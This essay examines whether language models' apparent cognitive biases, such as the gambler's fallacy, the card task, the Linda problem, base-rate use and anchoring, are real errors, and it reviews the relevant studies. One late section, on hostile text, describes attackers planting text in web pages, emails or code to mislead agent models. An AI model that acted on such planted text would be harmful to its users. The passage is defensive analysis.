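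But other researchers have found the fallacy in the same probability judgments. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* reports strong evidence for it from a more thorough analysis of the data, and disputes the claim that predictions and probabilities are disconnected. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the original results and agreed that people's predictions differ from the probabilities they give. But they used simpler tests and found that the probabilities also favoured a switch after a single outcome, and more strongly as the streak grew.

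The later analyses remove the main obstacle to Dorst's explanation but do not show that it is right. One of the models that fit the data reasonably well in the first of these analyses is a version of a 2010 model by Rabin and Vayanos. Dorst criticises the 2010 model for assuming that people are wrongly certain that the process is switchy. A better test would vary how much of a steady process people have seen. Dorst predicts that those who have seen more will stay closer to 50% and need a longer streak before they start to expect it to continue.

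### How language models handle random sequences

Language models also switch too often when they make up random sequences. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several older models for 20 coin flips at a time. Over eight flips, most models switched about 5 times, a rate of roughly 70%. A fair coin switches 3.5 times on average, a rate of 50%, and people switch about 60% of the time.

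Newer models still do this. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, although only about a quarter of random sequences would.

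Dorst's defence doesn't apply here, because Foster's instructions stated the probabilities and the models had nothing to learn about the process. We also can't infer much about the models' credences from their behaviour. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older model, to answer A with a 70% chance and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 trials, but gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. In another family of models, the mismatch between the requested and actual frequencies grew with every stage of training after pretraining. Formatting can matter too. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it put spaces between the flips and 38% when it didn't.

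A random number generator is a better remedy than more training on coin flips. When Foster gave the models one, their average error across nine target probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

Models make different errors when they have to learn a coin's bias from its flips. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven older open models up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. Small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The larger models' error is closer to expecting a streak to continue than to the gambler's fallacy.

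A model can also give too little weight to what it has been told. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that small models largely ignored being told how often a coin landed heads, but adjusted once they saw examples of its flips. The models' estimates followed Bayes' rule fairly well, assuming they gave less weight to older flips. Discounting older flips is sensible if the coin might change, but it wastes evidence if the coin is known to stay the same.

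### What training should target

When a question states that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, the right answer is 50% after any streak, and developers can safely train a model to give it. They should instead reward accurate probability estimates when the question doesn't specify how the tosses are generated.

Suppose a machine makes equal numbers of good and faulty parts, but each part has a 70% chance of being the same as the one before. A model trained to answer 50% after every streak would have an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 here, however many parts it saw. A second model starts with equal credence that the machine is steady and that it is sticky in this way. It sees 14 continuations and 6 switches, which are

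(0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶ = 5.2

times as likely if the machine is sticky. Its credence that the machine is sticky rises to 84%, and it gives the next continuation a probability of 67%. Its expected penalty is 0.211, close to the 0.21 of someone who knows exactly how the machine works.

Allowing for the possibility that a process is switchy or sticky reduces accuracy only slightly if the process turns out to be fair. A forecast of 51.4% for a switch, the average in Dorst's simulations, then has an expected penalty of 0.2502, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. To teach this kind of judgment, developers need training sequences from switchy and sticky processes as well as fair ones, in roughly the proportions that users will ask about. If every example came from a fair coin, even a model rewarded for accuracy would learn to always answer 50%.

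Bias benchmarks need the same distinction. *CogBias* (2026) classes the gambler's fallacy as "randomness misperception" and cites a 1985 study which concluded that basketball players' hot streaks were only chance. But Dorst notes that later work found a selection effect in that study, and that the original data support a hot hand once researchers correct for it. The selection effect appears even in three tosses of a fair coin. If you work out, for each sequence, what share of the tosses that follow a head are also heads, the average is 5/12, not 1/2. A player who scores on half of the shots that follow a hit may be doing better than chance. A model that correctly expects the streak to continue could then lose marks on a test item based on the 1985 conclusion.

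## The card task and the Linda problem: questions that can be read two ways

People can also dispute the right answer to a test item because they interpret the question differently. This happens with the card task and the Linda problem, two of the best-known puzzles in the psychology of reasoning. Most people answer the question the psychologist intended incorrectly, but their defenders argue that they have given a good answer to a different question.

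### Wason's card task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the card task, also called the selection task, in 1966. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7, and participants have to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true:

If a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other.

Only a card with an A and a number other than 2 would break the rule. The logically correct cards to turn over are therefore the A, which might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7, which might have an A on its back. Turning over the 2 can't reveal a violation, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 2.

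*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites results in which only 4% of participants chose this pair, while 46% chose the equivalent of the A and the 2, and 33% chose the A alone.

Oaksford and Chater argue that people treat the task as a scientific investigation. Suppose you want to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. You would probably ask people who had eaten tripe how they felt, and you might ask sick people what they had eaten. Asking healthy people what they had eaten could also turn up a counterexample, but most of them won't have eaten tripe, so you would usually learn little.

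### How much each card can tell you

On this account, people are trying to decide between two hypotheses about cards in general. Either every A goes with a 2 (dependence), or the letters and numbers have nothing to do with each other (independence). The best card to turn is the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and for someone with credence x in dependence it is

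−x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This equals 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

The following example uses the revised model that Oaksford and Chater set out in *Optimal data selection*, in its simplest form, where the rule has no exceptions. Suppose that 10% of cards have an A, 20% have a 2, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If you turn over the A, you are certain to find a 2 under dependence and have a 20% chance of finding one under independence, so the overall chance is 60%. Finding a 2 would raise your credence in dependence to 1/1.2, or 83%, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Finding any other number would rule out dependence and leave none. The expected gain is

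1 − (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.61 bits

The 7 is less useful. An A on its back would disprove the rule, but even under independence only 10% of 7s have one, so the overall chance of finding one is 5%. The 2 is a better choice because half of 2s have an A under dependence but only a tenth do under independence.

The table compares these results with the choices of 845 people in 34 experiments that Oaksford and Chater reviewed. The last column repeats the calculation for a pack in which 50% of cards have the first feature and 60% have the second.

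| Card | Expected gain, rare features | People who chose it | Expected gain, common features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature present (A) | 0.61 bits | 89% | 0.24 bits |
| Second feature present (2) | 0.15 bits | 62% | 0.09 bits |
| Second feature absent (7) | 0.05 bits | 25% | 0.31 bits |
| First feature absent (K) | 0.01 bits | 16% | 0.12 bits |

The ranking of the cards by informativeness matches people's choices when the features are rare, but when the features are common, the two most informative cards are the logically correct ones. The defence therefore depends on whether people have reason to treat the features as rare.

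Oaksford and Chater think they do, because most everyday categories are narrow. Very few things are tables, cars or gorillas, and broader categories would tell us less about what to expect. McKenzie and Mikkelsen found in 2000 that people who hear an if-then statement tend to assume both features are rare.

The assumption is harder to defend for some versions of the task, such as the common one whose rule says that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. About 19% of letters are vowels and half of all numbers are even. With those figures, turning over the odd number has an expected information gain of 0.10 bits and turning over the even number only 0.03, so people should prefer the odd number. Oaksford and Chater reply that the tasks rarely specify how common the features are, so people assume what is usually true of such rules.

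### How good is this defence?

The revised model fits the data well. Oaksford and Chater fitted the two frequencies separately to each experiment, and could not reject the model for 33 of the 34. The best-fitting frequencies averaged 22% and 27%, which makes both features fairly rare. Rival theories, on which people reason logically but represent the rule incompletely, fitted single experiments almost as well but fitted all of them together less well.

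The model also explains what happens when the rule contains a negation, such as "If a card has an A, it does not have a 2." People still tend to choose the A and the 2, which is now the logically correct pair. Most cards lack a 2, so the second feature of this rule is common, and the model predicts that people will look for violations. But a simpler explanation, called matching bias, is that people choose the cards the rule mentions and ignore the "not".

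Critics have also questioned whether the model describes good reasoning. Evans and Over called its standard incorrect, and Laming argued that a proper Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater reply that an equivalent measure of information meets Evans and Over's objection, and that their own assumptions are reasonable.

Part of the disagreement is about what the rule covers. If it covers only the four cards on the table, the 2 can't break it, so there is no point in turning it over. If the four cards are a sample from a large pack, turning over the 2 can provide evidence about the rest of the pack. Many versions of the task leave this unclear.

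As this defence predicts, people sometimes choose differently when the question is clearer. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The vast majority of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The task is clearly to catch people breaking the rule, so they are unlikely to read it as a question about whether age and drinking tend to go together.

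But clearer instructions don't always help. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues note in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that Wason found it hard to improve people's choices on the abstract task even after showing them which cards could disprove the rule. They also cite studies in which fewer than half of mathematics students and academic mathematicians answered correctly. Mathematicians are used to reading "if" strictly, so a different reading is unlikely to explain all their mistakes.

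### From Chinchilla to reasoning models

Dasgupta and colleagues gave the card task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote new problems so that the model could not have seen the answers in its training text. Some rules were realistic, such as one requiring passengers travelling abroad to show a passport. Others were arbitrary and linked unrelated features, such as plural words and positive emotions. Chinchilla did no better than chance on the arbitrary rules but fairly well on the realistic ones, as people do.

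In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts Oaksford and Chater's defence of people should extend it to Chinchilla. But Chinchilla's mistakes fit that defence poorly. People mostly go wrong by choosing the 2 instead of the 7. In most conditions, Chinchilla was about as likely to make the equivalent of that mistake as to choose the equivalent of the K instead of the A, and the K has almost no value on either reading of the task.

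Thorstad also argues that Chinchilla could learn the logical reading, because its performance improved when Dasgupta and colleagues put up to five solved examples in its prompt. He describes this as five rounds of pretraining, but they did not retrain the model. Realistic examples helped most, especially on other realistic rules, but performance on arbitrary rules stayed low. The examples brought the model close to a perfect score only on a much simpler task, with inferences such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas."

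Newer models do much better. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 160 new card problems, half with rules about what someone must or must not do and half with arbitrary rules about cards. A quarter of the rules of each kind had no negation, and the rest had one or two. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right two cards. These are the results for four open models that reason before answering, without any solved examples:

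| Model | Rules about what someone must do | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |

The gap between the two kinds of rule is similar in these models and in people, but the mistakes are different. On arbitrary rules with no negation in the second half, the models chose the equivalent of the 7 between 75% and 95% of the time, and the equivalent of the 2 at most 28% of the time. People choose the 2 much more often than the 7. The models therefore seem to be checking for violations, as the strict reading requires, but unreliably. Oaksford and Chater's argument gives developers no reason to preserve these mistakes.

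### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the second puzzle in 1983. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, with a degree in philosophy. As a student, she was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was also a feminist activist.

About 85% of people chose the second answer, which can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 10 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 10 can be feminist bank tellers. In general,

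P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller)

and the last term can't be more than 1. Ranking a combination of two claims above one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, defend this answer much as they defend people who give narrow 90% ranges. They propose that people are judging which answer is the better guess, and so give weight to how informative each answer is.

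They illustrate this with Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. The chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. If someone asks where he will go, "Yale" is a natural guess, although it is probably wrong. "Not Yale" has a 62% chance of being right, but it would be a strange answer because it is so uninformative.

To make this precise, they divide the possibilities into the complete answers to a question, and give each guess the value

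probability × J^(share of complete answers ruled out)

J represents how much the guesser cares about being informative. At J = 1, only probability matters. Linda's case has four complete answers, because she may or may not be a teller and may or may not be a feminist. "Bank teller" rules out half of them, and "feminist bank teller" rules out three quarters.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist, whatever her job. The probability that she is both is then 8%. If J is 4, the values of the two guesses are

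- bank teller: 0.10 × 4^(1/2) = 0.20
- feminist bank teller: 0.08 × 4^(3/4) = 0.23

so the less probable answer is the better guess. This is true whenever J is above about 2.44. By comparison, J has to be above 10.25 for "Yale" to be the best guess about Latif, so people need only a modest preference for informative answers to commit the fallacy.

The theory correctly predicts that people commit the fallacy more often when the added claim is more probable. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment by Tentori and Crupi about a man called Mark, who holds some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets he held, the more often people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist".

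In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the general idea but argues that this formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes another way to balance accuracy and specificity.

### Does the error survive clearer questions?

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than thirty years of experiments, concludes that misunderstandings explain only part of the effect. Some people might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so researchers added "a bank teller who isn't a feminist" as a third option. Others might misunderstand "and", so researchers stated that both events had to happen for a bet to pay out. Errors became less common in these experiments but did not go away, and with a suitable story, more than half of judgments can still be wrong. Experts also make these errors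 when judging probabilities in their own fields.

Bets with real money directly test the good-guess theory, because the bettor earns nothing extra for being informative. If a correct bet pays $100, then with the probabilities above, a bet on "bank teller" is worth $10 on average and a bet on "feminist bank teller" is worth $8. Fewer people choose "feminist bank teller" when betting, but the review reports that most still do.

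Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people sometimes bet this way. They suggest we assess guesses so often that we find it hard to consider probability separately, just as we can recognise a face without being able to describe it. This may explain the bets, but it doesn't justify them.

Asking about frequencies has a larger effect. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error becomes less common or disappears. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory predicts this, because an answer such as "10" is equally informative for either question. But we would also expect this result if people were making a simple mistake that is easier to notice when they picture one group inside another.

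The review describes another experiment that is difficult for the theory. People read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three descriptions:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

People thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so the third description should be a better guess than the second. But of those who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. A violin degree is good evidence that someone gives music lessons but no evidence that they own an umbrella. The review concludes that people are responding to how strongly the evidence supports the added claim, not to how probable the claim is.

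Dorst and Mandelkern suspect that details like the umbrella don't count as informative because they don't help answer any sensible question about the person. This is plausible, but it fits badly with a study they cite as evidence. In that study, 56% of people committed the fallacy with two unrelated claims, that a governor would raise a state's income tax and that the actress Bo Derek would win an Academy Award. If those two claims can help answer a single question, Dorst and Mandelkern need to explain why claims about mountaineering and umbrellas can't.

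### What should a model learn to answer?

A developer could train a model to always choose the A and the 7, and always rank "bank teller" above "feminist bank teller", but the model might learn a shortcut. If it learned never to turn over the card named in the second half of a rule, it would fail when the rule was "If a card has an A, it does not have a 2." If it learned that a description containing "and" is always less probable, it would wrongly rank "Linda is a bank teller" above "Linda is a feminist and enjoys reading". The second description isn't a special case of the first, and could easily be more probable.

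Even without shortcuts, a single fixed answer may be the wrong target, because small changes in the question can change what the user needs. Someone who asks whether any of four cards breaks a rule needs to turn over the A and the 7. Someone who can inspect only a few cards from a large pack, and wants to know whether As and 2s tend to go together, may do better with the A and the 2. A bettor should choose "bank teller", but a novelist who wants a plausible guess about Linda's life would find a more specific answer more useful.

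Developers could train a model to make this distinction by giving it pairs of prompts that share the same facts but ask different questions, and rewarding it for answering the question asked. The pairs should include rules with negations, both common and rare features, and combined descriptions that are not special cases of the alternative.

Chinchilla's answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When Dasgupta and colleagues asked it whether an argument was valid, it mostly said yes if the conclusion was believable and no if it wasn't. When they asked it to pick the conclusion that followed from the premises, it was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made little difference. The model could follow the logic fairly well, but asking it whether an argument was valid led it to judge whether the conclusion was believable instead.

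Many users need the strict reading but don't know that they have to ask for it. Suppose a contract requires a landlord to return the deposit to any tenant who gives a month's notice. A lawyer looking for violations should check the tenants who gave notice and the deposits that the landlord kept. Checking the returned deposits would waste time, even if few tenants gave notice and few deposits were returned. Similarly, a programmer testing whether every request from a blocked account is refused has to look at the requests that were accepted. Software rules can also be as arbitrary as the rules about letters and numbers, on which Abe and colleagues found that even the best reasoning model they tested was wrong 30% of the time.

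A specific medical diagnosis can sound more convincing than a general one while being less probable. If a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia and a 20% chance of pneumonia caused by one bacterium, a doctor who judges the second more likely may choose a drug that doesn't work against the other causes.

When a question could be asking for either a probability or a guess, the model should give the probability. A user who wanted a guess loses little by getting a correct probability, particularly if the model adds the more specific guess afterwards, but a user who wanted a probability may act on a guess without noticing the difference. For example, a model asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller should choose "bank teller", and can add that if she is one, she is probably a feminist too.

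## Relying on past data and on the prompt: a drug-interaction classifier and a code generator

People can also disagree about which information a reasoner should use. Two early studies found that language models used information the researchers thought the models should ignore. A drug classifier relied on how common each answer had been in its training data, and a code generator copied misleading code from its prompt. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad defends both models. His defence of the classifier is strong, but the strength of his defence of the code generator depends on where the text in the prompt comes from.

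### Drug descriptions without the medical terms

Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, trained a classifier to read a sentence about two drugs and label how they interact. Four labels stood for kinds of interaction, and a fifth, Negative, meant that the sentence described none. In the data, 85.2% of drug pairs were Negative, and the rarest label covered only 0.6%. The classifier was BERT, an early and small language model. (Thorstad calls it GPT-3, but Lin and Ng used GPT-3 only to write paraphrases for another experiment.)

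Lin and Ng then took 100 test sentences, 20 from each label, and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that a model with no information about the drugs can do no better than guess evenly, giving each label to 20% of the sentences. Their availability bias score for a label is the gap between 20% and the share of sentences that received it. The highest possible score is 80, which a label gets when the classifier gives it to every sentence.

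The table shows the scores for Negative, the shares they imply, and how well each classifier did on ordinary sentences. The last column is an F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the real interactions and raises few false alarms.

| Training examples | Bias score for Negative | Share labelled Negative | F1 on real interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% | 5.0% |
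| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% | 80.4% |

The classifier with the lowest bias score performed worst, and the best classifier had a score twice as high. A developer who chose between them by this score would pick the one that had learned almost nothing.

### Why the base rate is a good answer

Thorstad replies that the classifier had learned the useful fact that most drug pairs in such texts don't interact. By Bayes' rule, someone who receives no new evidence should keep their prior, and here the prior for Negative is about 85%.

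Psychologists have criticised people for ignoring base rates. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about engineers and lawyers, participants answered 50% after reading an uninformative sketch, when they should have kept to the base rate. Lin and Ng's standard would require a model to make the same error.

The even spread also makes predictions worse. On sentences with no information about the drugs, a classifier that picks one of the five labels at random is right 20% of the time, while one that always answers Negative is right 85.2% of the time. The even spread also has a higher log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the right label. Its loss is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, on every sentence, while giving each label its share of the training data has an average loss of 0.86 bits.

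Thorstad also objects that the even spread depends on how many labels someone happened to choose. If Lin and Ng had combined the four kinds of interaction into one label, the "unbiased" probability of Negative would have risen from 20% to 50%, even though the drugs were the same.

Thorstad also suggests that the classifier relied on the base rate too little, if anything. A classifier that labelled 85.2% of the sentences Negative would score 65.2. Four of the five classifiers scored lower, but the one trained on 100 examples scored 77.7. However, Lin and Ng counted only the top label for each sentence, so 65.2 is the wrong comparison. A classifier that was 85.2% confident of Negative for every sentence would always choose it and score 80.

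All five classifiers scored below 80, but this doesn't show that they relied too little on the base rate. The sentences still contained clues. In one of Lin and Ng's examples, a drug "competes with" something, which hints at an interaction. The fully trained classifier labelled 28% of the sentences as interactions, which may have been reasonable. 80% of the sentences had originally described an interaction, because Lin and Ng had drawn equally from every label. The classifier had no information about this sampling, so a large gap between its answers and the truth is poor evidence of bad reasoning, as it was with quiz questions chosen for being hard.

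### When to correct for the base rate

Lin and Ng worried that the classifier's most common mistake with interacting drugs was to label them Negative, and that a doctor who trusted that label could harm a patient. A developer can deal with this without changing the probabilities. If missing an interaction is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert a pharmacist whenever the probability of an interaction is above 1/21, or about 5%. An uninformative sentence, with a 14.8% chance of describing an interaction, would then trigger an alert even though Negative is by far the most likely label.

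The classifier's probabilities need correcting when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. Suppose a hospital sends the classifier only suspicious cases, half of which are real interactions. In training, the odds of Negative were 85.2 to 14.8, or 5.76 to 1. If the classifier now gives Negative a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the hospital should divide those odds by 5.76. The result is 0.69 to 1, a probability of 41%, so an interaction is now more likely than not. The correction should use the hospital's own base rate, and should assume an even spread over the five labels only if all five are equally common there.

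A base rate learned from text can also be wrong about the world. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024), the psychologists Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter argue that language models treat repetition as evidence, although a copied article adds no new information. They cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original, and findings that language systems were three to six times as likely to link "he" as "she" with high-status jobs such as doctor, a bigger gap than in real employment. Thorstad's reply can't justify exaggerating a base rate in this way.

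Thorstad describes an even spread of answers on blank sentences as Lin and Ng's solution, but they measured the pattern without proposing a correction. They trained one classifier on balanced data, with 2,000 examples of each label. For three of the four kinds of interaction, its wrong answers were still most often Negative, so the study provides no evidence that balancing the labels solved the problem.

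The base rate can't explain this result, because it was 20% in the balanced data. Lin and Ng suggest that it happened because the Negative sentences were more varied. They also had to repeat sentences to reach 2,000 examples of each type of interaction. If the training set had the same mix as the full data, it held only about 150 different examples of the rarest type. More varied examples of interactions would probably help more than a penalty for answering Negative.

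Newer models use base rates well when a question states them. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 problems about interpreting test results. For example, a test might detect 90% of cases and give a false alarm for 10% of the rest. The probability that a positive result is a real case is then 8.3% if the base rate is 1%, and 50% if it is 10%. Jhang reports that models do this arithmetic nearly perfectly when they work through the update. Asking them to attach weights to several candidate answers, which was meant to improve their answers, increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

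### Anchoring in people

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number that someone has just considered. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people spun a wheel, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after the wheel showed 10 and 45% after it showed 65. Psychologists measure the effect with an anchoring index, the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

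(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that people simply moved with it.

The index alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Thorstad gives the example of house buyers, who offer more when the asking price is higher. This is reasonable, because asking prices carry information about value. Suppose your own estimate typically misses by s, the number you hear typically misses by t, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate combination gives that number a weight of

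s² / (s² + t²)

and this weight is also the anchoring index. If your own estimate typically misses by 20 and the number by 10, the index should be 0.8. If you already know the answer to within 2, it should be 0.04. For a number from a wheel, it should be zero. Anchoring is therefore a bias only when someone gives a number more weight than it deserves.

People clearly do this with the wheel. Resource-rationality, the idea that good reasoning makes the best use of limited time and effort, offers a partial defence. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) proposed a model in which people start from an initial value and improve it in small steps. According to *Pause before action*, a person in this model repeatedly considers a slightly different estimate, and the more plausible it is compared with the current one, the more likely they are to adopt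 it. Early steps improve the estimate a lot and later ones very little, but every step takes time.

Suppose someone starts 40 points from the best estimate and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance (the numbers are invented). The first step removes 8 points, the second 6.4, and the eighth only 1.7. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes at least 2 points, the person should stop after seven steps, still 8.4 points away on the side of the anchor. If half a point is enough, they should take 13 steps and end 2.2 points away.

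The account predicts that people will adjust less when they lose more by taking longer. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this and concluded that people choose a nearly optimal balance between speed and accuracy. Other evidence is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally tired people adjusted less, but in its own study, waking people in the night did not increase anchoring.

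The account explains why people stop early, but not why they start from a random number. Thorstad notes that for two decades, studies that traced people's thinking found no sign of step-by-step adjustment in the wheel experiment and others like it. Researchers have found such adjustment when people supply their own starting point, such as using 1776 to estimate when Washington became president. The defence therefore fits these cases much better than it fits the wheel experiment.

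### Tempting but wrong code

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, looked for anchoring in two early code generators, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. They used a standard set of 164 programming problems, each with a description of what a function should do and some examples of correct results. Before each problem they placed a misleading version of the same function, which began with the first lines of a correct solution and then went wrong. For example, when the function was supposed to find the elements two lists have in common, the misleading version went on to print both lists.

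This consistently made both models less accurate. When the prompt included at least one correct line, Codex copied the misleading loop in 32% to 61% of its solutions and the print statement in 26% to 44%. The models often mixed these lines with their own code, so they weren't just repeating the whole function.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the experiment provides no evidence that the models started from the wrong code and adjusted it. This is true, but it matters little to a developer, whose users get broken programs whether or not the models did this.

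His second objection is that the misleading function was relevant, since it had the right name and began correctly. Using relevant information is not a bias, so critics have to show that the models used it too much. The fall in accuracy is some evidence of this. A careful programmer could also have seen that the misleading lines didn't fit the description and worked examples in the prompt. But a model that relies heavily on nearby code might still do better on ordinary prompts, where that code is usually right. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much this reliance helps when the earlier code is correct.

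Thorstad's strongest objection is that it was reasonable for the models to treat the prompt as relevant. They were trained on code that people wrote to get things done, not to trick a model. Similarly, readers of a philosophy paper don't assume that its author has lied about every study in it.

Two other experiments by Jones and Steinhardt help to test this defence. In the first, they put an unrelated function before the problem, and that function ended with "pass", a Python command that does nothing. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 3.0%, and "pass" appeared in 92.7% of its answers. In the second, Codex had to write a function that added its inputs but had a name that suggested multiplying them. Codex's accuracy fell from 100% to under 5%, and it often wrote code that multiplied the inputs instead.

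Jones and Steinhardt observe that such answers may be good predictions of what appears on GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied the models' training data. A file that begins with one unfinished function may well contain more, so copying "pass" could be sensible if the task is to predict the rest of the file. But the user wanted a working function. Thorstad's defence shows at most that Codex was good at the task it had been trained on, and developers then needed to train it on the task users cared about.

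GPT-3's errors in Jones and Steinhardt's test are harder to excuse. They gave it statements such as "The length of the Mississippi river (in miles) is greater than 1000" and then asked for the length. The statements were true and relevant, so moving an estimate somewhat towards the number could be reasonable. But 67% of GPT-3's revised estimates exactly matched the number in the statement. A river longer than 1,000 miles can't be 1,000 miles long, so these answers contradicted the prompt.

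### When the text may be hostile

The presumption of relevance is reasonable for a user's prompt. It is much weaker when a model works as an agent and reads web pages, emails and other people's code, because an attacker may have written some of that text to mislead the model.

Trusting text can be a mistake even when the risk is small. Suppose that reusing a piece of code saves 5 minutes if the code is safe, but leads to 2,000 minutes of repairs if an attacker planted it. Reusing it without checking is worthwhile only if attackers planted fewer than about 1 piece in 400. The share of hostile text also depends on the model's behaviour, since attackers have more reason to plant text if models tend to act on it. A model therefore can't safely trust a prompt just because most of its past prompts contained no hostile text.

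A model needs to rely on some sources more than others. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models are poor at this because their training adjusts them to every text without recording how reliable it was. A model that gave all text the same weight would rely too heavily on what strangers wrote and not enough on what its user writes.

Thorstad accepts that models should learn to expect manipulation if their training includes manipulative examples, so his argument gives developers no reason to avoid such training. The developer knows what the model will have to read, just as a developer who has checked a model's answers knows how often it is wrong. The training should also include helpful context, because a model that saw only misleading code would learn to ignore the user's existing program.

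### Anchoring in newer models

Codex solved only a third of the test problems even without misleading code, so its results are weak evidence about current models. Later studies of anchoring have mostly used numbers as anchors, and their results conflict. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, but the effects varied widely in size. Jhang cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring, and another in which stronger GPT models still anchored on a number after being told to ignore it.

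Part of the disagreement may come from how much relevant information the models already had. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model almost copied the anchor. The paper puts the human figure at about 0.49. The model's pattern roughly matches the weighting formula if the anchor is informative, since a reasoner who knows the answer should ignore the anchor and one who knows nothing should follow it. The paper notes that questions on which the model has partial information would be a better test.

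Following an anchor because you are unsure makes sense only if your confidence is accurate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that Owusu and Feldman found models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, and were susceptible to them when unsure, even if they were right. Training that improves calibration might also improve how models respond to anchors.

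Some anchors should be given no weight. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a decision model called Jev read the sentence "Two dice were tossed", followed by their total, and then read about a shoplifting case. The total was clearly irrelevant, but it affected the prison sentence implied by Jev's answers. Experienced legal professionals have made the same mistake. Jev answered each of nine trick questions correctly all 500 times, so it was not generally careless. But its confidence about the prison sentence never averaged above 17.6%, so this is another case of anchoring under uncertainty.

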